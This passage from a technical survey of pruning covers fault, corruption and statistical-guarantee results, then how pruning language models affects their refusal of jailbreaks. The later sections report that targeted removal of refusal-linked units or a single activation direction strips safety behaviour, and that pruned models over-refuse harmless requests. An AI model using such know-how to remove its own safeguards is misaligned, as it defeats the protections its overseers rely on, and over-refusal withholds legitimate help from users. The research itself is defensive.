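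|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 60.47 ± 29.54 |
| 20% | 80.89 ± 13.83 | 71.07 ± 10.55 |
| 40% | 93.60 ± 1.36 | 81.07 ± 4.67 |
| 60% | 89.10 ± 7.02 | 78.95 ± 7.37 |
| 80% | 72.36 ± 16.96 | 54.82 ± 17.83 |

Without faults, every version had about 98% clean accuracy. At a fault rate of 80%, all of them were close to guessing.

Dangarikar and Merkel conclude that pruning did not significantly increase sensitivity to faults, but the results in the table don't rule out a large effect. Under PGD, the network with 40% sparsity was 21 points more accurate than the unpruned one, but the standard error of this difference is 13 points. The gap between 40% and 80% sparsity looks more convincing, at 26 points with a standard error of 8, but it is one of ten possible comparisons between the five sparsity levels, and five runs per level are too few to be conclusive.

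The damage depended heavily on which weights failed. To measure this properly, we could apply many random fault patterns to each trained network and separate the variation between patterns from the variation between training runs.

Adversarial training made the network more sensitive to faults. Its clean accuracy began to fall at lower fault rates than that of an ordinarily trained network, and the gap was visible at fault rates above 20%. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training produces a carefully placed class boundary that faults easily disturb, but did not test this.

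The study also leaves out weights that get stuck at a non-zero value. On a chip that stores the pruned connections as zeros, such faults could switch those connections back on. A very sparse network has many more zeros than active weights, so these faults could affect it differently.

In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) tested networks with three layers at 99% sparsity followed by a dense layer. Training changed the connections of the sparse layers after every epoch. They then removed connections at random, shuffled the weights among the connections and attacked the inputs. They conclude that these networks are efficient and robust, though the tests used only simple datasets such as MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing.

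### Corrupted images at 80% and 90% sparsity

Sharpness-aware training treats the weights much as S2AP treats the scores, lowering the worst loss within a small distance $\rho$ of their current values:

$$\min_w \max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} L(w + e).$$

In September 2026, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato, in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, adjusted $\rho$ for pruning. If a network with $D$ weights has sparsity $s$, a change of length $\rho$ spreads over only $(1-s)D$ survivors. Its absolute values then add up to roughly $\rho\sqrt{2(1-s)D/\pi}$. Divided by the original number of weights, the average change shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{1-s}$. To keep this average constant, they use

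$$\rho(s) = \frac{\rho_0}{\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

With their starting value of 0.5, the radius grows to 1.12 at 80% sparsity and 1.58 at 90%.

This derivation counts removed weights as zeros in the average. Averaging only over the surviving weights gives the opposite result. At 90% sparsity, a fixed radius already moves each surviving weight 3.2 times as far as in the dense network, and the adjusted radius moves it ten times as far. The formula is therefore one possible choice, and only experiments can show whether it helps.

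Ueno and colleagues raised the sparsity gradually over 220 epochs. They tested ResNet-18 on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaging over 19 corruptions at five strengths, and ResNet-50 on a corrupted 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their full method also replaces the rule that selects connections. HAP, which selects by curvature, and AdaSAP, an earlier sharpness-aware method, are two of their baselines. The results are averages over three seeds:

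| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | ImageNet subset, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 96.12 | 78.19 | 53.37 | 44.58 |
| HAP, 80% | 95.29 | 75.08 | 48.97 | 42.13 |
| AdaSAP, 80% | 93.59 | 72.38 | 45.64 | 35.74 |
| Full method, 80% | 96.00 | 77.81 | 52.63 | 44.45 |
| HAP, 90% | 95.76 | 75.88 | 47.22 | 39.36 |
| AdaSAP, 90% | 89.62 | 67.69 | 37.70 | 31.27 |
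| Full method, 90% | 96.12 | 77.74 | 51.16 | 43.17 |

Accuracy on clean images again understates the damage from pruning. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, HAP lost 0.4 points of accuracy on clean images and 2.3 on corrupted ones. The full method stayed close to the dense network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but lost about two points on CIFAR-100.

The adjusted radius contributed little to this result. Ueno and colleagues tested four selection rules with and without it, at both sparsities, on the ImageNet subset. Adding it changed accuracy on corrupted images by −0.52 to +0.80 points, and no gain was clearly larger than its standard error. Seven of the eight changes were positive, so a small benefit is still plausible.

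Changing the selection rule raised accuracy more than adjusting the radius did. An older rule, Optimal Brain Damage, ranks a connection by its curvature times its squared weight. The new rule multiplies the curvature by $|w|$ instead, which favours small weights where the loss is sensitive. With a fixed radius at 90% sparsity, the new rule raised accuracy on the corrupted ImageNet subset from 39.59% to 42.88%. Adjusting the radius then added 0.29 points.

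We cannot tell whether the new rule found better connections or only a better share to keep in each layer. Both rules rank connections over the whole network, and they kept different shares of each layer. Testing a random mask that keeps the same share of each layer as the new rule would help to separate these effects. The study did not include attacks, so its results don't show whether the pruned networks are adversarially robust.

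### Choosing a sparsity level with a statistical guarantee

People often prune until accuracy on held-out data falls below a threshold, then keep the last network that met it. That network may have met the threshold by luck, especially after many attempts. *Confident magnitude-based neural network pruning* (Alvarez, 2024) replaces this rule with a series of statistical tests called Learn then Test. The method is distribution-free, meaning it assumes nothing about how the images are distributed except that they are independent draws from the same source.

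We first choose the highest acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and the probability $\delta$ with which the guarantee may fail. For each sparsity, the hypothesis to reject is that the true error exceeds $\alpha$. If the pruned network makes $k$ errors on $n$ calibration images, the p-value is

$$P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \le k\big),$$

the probability of making so few errors if the true rate were exactly $\alpha$. Testing starts with the unpruned network and raises the sparsity in small steps. It stops at the first p-value above $\delta$, and we use the last sparsity that passed.

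With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error of the chosen network is at most $\alpha$. This guarantee holds regardless of the number of tests, because the procedure can choose an unacceptable network only if it wrongly passes the first unacceptable sparsity in the sequence, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

The method requires the error rate on the calibration set to be below the threshold $\alpha$ by a margin that shrinks as the set grows. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $\delta = 10\%$, a network may make at most 40 errors on 1,000 images (4.0%) or 423 errors on 9,000 images (4.7%).

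Alvarez used 9,000 calibration images to prune a small MNIST classifier by magnitude, without fine-tuning. With an error limit of 3%, the method allowed 65% sparsity at $\delta = 5\%$ and 72% at $\delta = 20\%$. With a limit of 5%, it allowed 78% at every $\delta$ tested. The method allowed much less pruning of a network that outlines tumours in colonoscopy images. For that network, the loss was one minus the overlap between the regions marked by the pruned and full networks, and even a limit of 10% allowed only 10% sparsity.

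These experiments used clean images. In a robustness test, an image should count as an error if any alteration within the attack limit makes the network misclassify it. An attack finds only some of these images, so it makes the p-value too small. Suppose the acceptable robust error is 55% and the network's true robust error is 56%. With 1,000 images and $\delta = 10\%$, the network passes if the attack causes at most 529 errors. If the attack causes only 510, the network passes when it should fail.

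A valid guarantee against all alterations requires a certificate for each image. If we count every image without a certificate as an error, we may overcount errors but never undercount them. We can instead define an error as a failure under AutoAttack with fixed settings, but then the guarantee doesn't cover stronger attacks.

The choice of $\alpha$ also needs care because the procedure starts with the dense network. If that network's robust error is already 50%, the procedure fails a 5% limit at the first step. Alvarez offers a useful alternative for clean images, counting only those that the full network classifies correctly and the pruned one does not. The robust version would apply the same count to images under attack.

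Each sparsity level needs a new attack on its own pruned network, so testing 100 levels would take a lot of computation. A short list such as 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% is more practical. If the networks need fine-tuning, we have to finish it before using the calibration images, which must not be used to train the weights or choose the masks. The calibration images must also come from the same source as the images the network will process in use, so a guarantee based on clear photographs does not apply to photographs taken in fog.

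## Pruning language models and their safety behaviour

HARP and HYDRA rely on long fine-tuning, which few groups can afford for a language model with billions of weights. Most methods for large models therefore rank connections by a fixed criterion, measured on a small calibration set, and do little or no training afterwards. This calibration set is a hundred or so example inputs used to help choose the mask, whereas the calibration images in the previous section tested networks after pruning. Learned masks are less common at this scale, although Huang and colleagues trained deterministic ones for whole components. Liu and colleagues also trained masks, but for a BERT model, which is much smaller.

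Robustness also means something different for language models. A robust model refuses harmful requests, including jailbreaks that, for example, disguise the request as role play or hide it in an image. It must also stay useful, because a model that refuses everything or produces gibberish would also give no harmful answers.

### Magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT

Magnitude pruning needs no calibration data. Wanda uses such data to give the connection from input $j$ to unit $i$ the score

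$$|w_{ij}|\, \|X_j\|_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all calibration tokens (words or pieces of words). It removes the lowest-scoring fraction of each unit's incoming connections, so every layer has the same keep rate.

SparseGPT also corrects the surviving weights. If $w$ holds the weights coming into one unit, the corrected weights $\tilde w$ should minimise

$$\|(w - \tilde w)X\|_2^2,$$

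with $\tilde w_j = 0$ for every removed connection. Suppose a unit has weights of 1 and 0.2 on two inputs, each with a mean square of 1, and the average product of the inputs is 0.8. Removing the second connection causes a mean squared error of 0.04. Raising the first weight to 1.16 reduces the error to 0.014, because the first input partly replaces the second. SparseGPT approximates this correction layer by layer, without retraining the model.

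None of these criteria measures refusal. If the calibration set contains only ordinary text, an input feature that activates only on harmful requests has a norm near zero, so Wanda removes its connections first.

### Scoring connections by their response to a safety prompt

Safety-potential pruning changes the signal term in Wanda's score. Li, Wang and Duan (2026), in *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining*, run the calibration inputs twice, once with a safety prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful content and once without it. If $A_j^{S}$ and $A_j^{N}$ are the values of input $j$ in the two runs, the score is

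$$|w_{ij}| \sqrt{\max\big(\|A_j^{S}\|_2^2 - \|A_j^{N}\|_2^2,\ 0\big)}.$$

Suppose two connections both have a weight of 0.5. The first has an input norm of 3.0 with the prompt and 2.9 without it, and the second has 1.0 and 0.2. Wanda's scores, calculated from the norms with the prompt, are 1.5 and 0.5, so the first connection ranks higher. The safety-potential scores are 0.38 and 0.49, so the second ranks higher.

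The calibration set was 128 images of things like guns, blood and alcohol, each with a request to describe the scene. Li and colleagues tested models that take both images and text on three collections of jailbreaks. The defence success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that receive a response which an automatic classifier labels as safe. These are averages over the three collections, all with the safety prompt:

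| Model and sparsity | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda | Safety-potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B, 20% | 78.0 | 73.9 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 83.9 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B, 50% | 78.0 | 70.3 | 71.1 | 70.4 | 83.5 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, 20% | 86.6 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B, 50% | 86.6 | 87.8 | 95.5 | 94.4 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 20% | 90.6 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 92.0 | 91.2 |
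| Qwen2-VL-7B, 50% | 90.6 | 92.7 | 79.9 | 89.8 | 99.2 |

At 20% sparsity, safety-potential pruning had a clear advantage only on LLaVA. At 50% sparsity, it beat the best other criterion by 12.4, 1.0 and 6.5 points. On a smaller Qwen model with two billion weights, SparseGPT did better at 50% sparsity, scoring 86.0% against 83.2% for safety-potential pruning.

A high defence success rate can also come from damage to the model. Li and colleagues repeated the scoring with a general prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", in place of the safety prompt. At 50% sparsity, LLaVA scored with the general prompt had a higher defence success rate on one collection (100%, compared with 89.2% with the safety prompt) but lower accuracy on questions about text in images (47.5%, compared with 57.5%). At this sparsity, the safety prompt therefore mainly helped preserve usefulness. Results at 50% also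 varied much more between random calibration samples than results at 20%.

### Why Llama-2's result does not carry over to Vicuna

Li and colleagues also pruned two models that take only text. They combined 225 harmful tasks with ten jailbreak prompts, giving 2,250 requests. The defence success rates at 50% sparsity were:

| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat: no safety prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat: safety prompt | Vicuna-7B: no safety prompt | Vicuna-7B: safety prompt |
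|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 69.6 | 90.2 | 5.4 | 13.0 |
| Magnitude | 75.3 | 98.4 | 3.1 | 13.2 |
| SparseGPT | 73.4 | 93.6 | 3.1 | 12.9 |
| Wanda | 75.2 | 96.4 | 1.7 | 13.7 |
| Safety-potential | 91.6 | 99.3 | 6.3 | 8.2 |

The pruned Llama-2 reached 91.6% without a safety prompt, slightly more than the unpruned model reached with one. The same method raised Vicuna's score by less than one point, to 6.3%, and made Vicuna worse when the safety prompt was included.

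The most likely reason is that pruning can only preserve or strengthen refusal the model has already learned. Llama-2-7B-Chat had safety training, while Vicuna learned mainly from user-shared conversations. Adding the safety prompt to the unpruned Vicuna raised its defence success rate by only 7.6 points, so the change in its activations gives little information about which connections support refusal. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) similarly found that pruning weights tied to harmful answers increased refusal in models with safety training and decreased it in models without.

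Results also depend on the test. InstructBLIP contains the same Vicuna model, yet without pruning or a safety prompt, its defence success rate averaged 72.7% on the image-based collections. Li and colleagues suggest that combining images and text provides more safety-related structure for pruning to use. But the two models also received different requests, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of images.

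Llama-2 also lost some usefulness. Its accuracy on OpenBookQA, a test of four-choice elementary science questions, fell from 33.2% to 28.8%. Random guessing gives 25%, so the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

### Removing weights tied to unsafe outputs

A pruning method can also target weights that are active when the model gives harmful answers. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) compute Wanda-style scores on the model's responses, leaving out the prompts. They then divide each connection's score on unsafe responses by its score on safe ones. The weight appears in both scores and largely cancels, so the ratio mainly shows whether the connection's input is more active during unsafe responses.

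Si and colleagues collect the model's own answers to a set of prompts, label them with a safety classifier and sort the safe and unsafe answers into 32 clusters each, from which they pick representative examples. They then prune the model in steps, each of which removes 10% of the weights in one component, such as the output matrix of an attention layer, until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone. A beam search tracks several promising sequences of removals instead of following only the best next step.

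On Mistral-7B, the beam search reduced unsafe responses from 22.8% to 1.17%. The success rates of four automated jailbreak attacks fell from 46–54% to 0.7–22%. But the model refused 46.0% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 22.7%, and its usefulness score fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. Removing 3% of the weights in a single uniform step was much worse, with 11.2% unsafe responses and a usefulness score of 2.70.

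Larger models showed a similar pattern. On Mistral-Small, which has about 23 billion weights, unsafe responses fell from 15.8% to 3.83%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 16.3% to 24.3%. These results show that pruning can change a model's behaviour. They do not show that a substantially smaller model would be equally safe, because a sparsity of 3% saves almost no memory or computation.

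### Protecting channels when a prompt looks harmful

Alignment-aware probe pruning aims to save computation while preserving a model's refusal behaviour. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) choose which channels to prune for each batch of prompts. A channel is one input to a weight matrix, together with all its connections. The choice depends on the prompts but involves no random sampling.

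Before each full run, a small probe estimates how active every channel will be. The ordinary score combines this activity with the channel's weights. The method also stores typical activity patterns for general text, harmless prompts and harmful prompts. Let $p$ be the current pattern, scaled so that its entries add up to 1, and let $q_{\text{safe}}$ and $q_{\text{harm}}$ be the stored patterns for harmless and harmful prompts. The protection should switch on when

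$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{safe}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_{\text{harm}}) \ge \tau,$$

which means that the current pattern is closer to the harmful one by at least $\tau$. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts its description.) When protection is on, the method first keeps the channels most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels, and fills the remaining places by the ordinary score.

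At a pruning ratio of 30%, the refusal rates on a collection of jailbreak prompts were:

| Model | Random pruning | Ordinary probe pruning | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The paper's headline improvement of 50% over ordinary probe pruning applies only to Llama-2; the gains were 13% for Gemma and 37% for Qwen. On Qwen, the method also cut the pruned model's failure-to-refuse rate from 16.9% to 9.2%. The evidence on usefulness is thin, because Patel and colleagues measured how accurately the models separated harmful from harmless prompts but did not test their general abilities. The protection also depends on recognising a harmful prompt, so a well-disguised request might not trigger it.

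### Refusal that depends on few units

Pruning is more dangerous if a small number of units produce most of a model's refusals. Let the refusal margin $r$ measure how strongly the model favours refusing over complying, so that it refuses when $r > 0$. Near its current state, we can approximate the margin as

$$r = b + \sum_j c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the contribution of unit $j$ and $b$ is the part that does not depend on these units. Suppose $b = 0$ and $r = 10$. If two units contribute 5 each, removing both eliminates the margin. If a hundred units contribute 0.1 each, removing any two leaves 9.8.

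Random pruning shows the same difference. If each unit is kept independently with probability 0.5, both large units disappear in a quarter of masks, while the chance that 30 or fewer of the hundred small units survive is below one in 10,000.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, derive a bound for the worst case. If pruning removes any set of up to $K$ units, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality guarantees that the remaining margin is at least

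$$r - \sqrt{K \sum_j c_j^2}.$$

Refusal therefore survives if $r$ is larger than the square root. For the same total margin, the bound is much better when the contributions are spread across many units. Suppose $K = 2$ and the total margin is 10. If two units contribute 5 each, the sum of squares is 50 and the guaranteed margin is zero. If a hundred units contribute 0.1 each, the sum of squares is 1 and the guaranteed margin is 8.6.

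The bound assumes that removing some units does not change what the others contribute, but in a real network, removing units changes the inputs to all later layers. Xie and colleagues therefore describe their analysis as a local explanation, not a global guarantee.

### Random removal as part of the safety objective

To spread refusal over more units, Xie and colleagues retrain the model with some of its units missing. They first estimate which units support refusal most and keep those switched off throughout training. Every other unit in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, survives with keep probability $p = 0.85$, and the method divides its output by $p$. If $m$ is the random mask, training adjusts the feed-forward weights to minimise

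$$\mathbb{E}_m\big[L_{\text{refusal}}\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_m\big[L_{\text{benign}}\big].$$

The first loss is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the second is low when it answers harmless ones well. All units are restored after training, so the deployed model is deterministic.

The random mask leaves the average refusal margin unchanged but gives it the variance $\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j c_j^2$, as in the formula for rescaled connections earlier. If the refusal loss $\phi$ is convex and its second derivative is at least $\mu$ over the relevant range, then

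$$\mathbb{E}_m[\phi(\tilde r)] \ge \phi(r) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\frac{1-p}{p} \sum_j c_j^2,$$

where $\tilde r$ is the margin under the mask. The added term is the same sum of squares that weakens the bound, so training under random removal penalises concentrated refusal. With $p = 0.85$, the standard deviation of the margin is 3.0 for two units contributing 5 each and 0.42 for a hundred contributing 0.1. The penalty fades once the model refuses confidently, however. For the loss $\log(1+e^{-r})$, the second derivative is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.00005 at a margin of 10.

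In the main test, Xie and colleagues removed about 3,700 units that supported refusal, selecting them separately for each trained model. After this pruning, the original Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 requests, while the version with the new training did so for 9. Scores on science and mathematics questions rose slightly, and refusals of harmless requests increased only from 4.0% to 4.8%.

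Most of this gain did not require random removal. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning, or with only one of the two kinds of removal, gave between 21 and 38 harmful answers. When 1,000 units were switched off during training instead of 8,000, the model gave no harmful answers in the main test but answered only 32.5% of harmless requests.

Two other studies support training with refusal-related units missing. Ying, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mask2Shield*, switch these units off only for harmful requests and train the complete model to preserve its original answers to harmless ones. Across ten model configurations, the number of harmful answers after targeted removal fell from 80–279 to 1–44, again out of 313. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, switch the units off gradually, so that the model does not lose most of its refusal behaviour at the start. On four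 models, this lowered harmfulness scores from 0.71–0.81 to 0.11–0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Spreading refusal over many units does not always protect it. Xie and colleagues' Qwen model still gave 289 harmful answers under an intervention that cancels a single direction in the model's activations, compared with 299 from the original. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's method resisted this kind of intervention much better, reducing the score from 0.70 to 0.09 on a different Qwen model. Xie and colleagues did not test ordinary pruning at sparsities of 20% to 50%, which removes far more of the model but does not specifically target refusal.

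### Testing the model after pruning

Pruning can make a model less safe, so we have to test safety on the pruned model. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing whole layers from small language models reduced the share of unsafe prompts they refused from between 66% and 97%, depending on the model family, to between 29% and 51%.

Retraining a pruned model can change its safety behaviour again. The unpruned Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples restored its tendency to refuse both kinds of prompt. After retraining on a mixture without safety examples, the model refused 6% of harmless prompts but only 50% of unsafe ones. The final safety test therefore has to come after any retraining and include both unsafe and harmless prompts.
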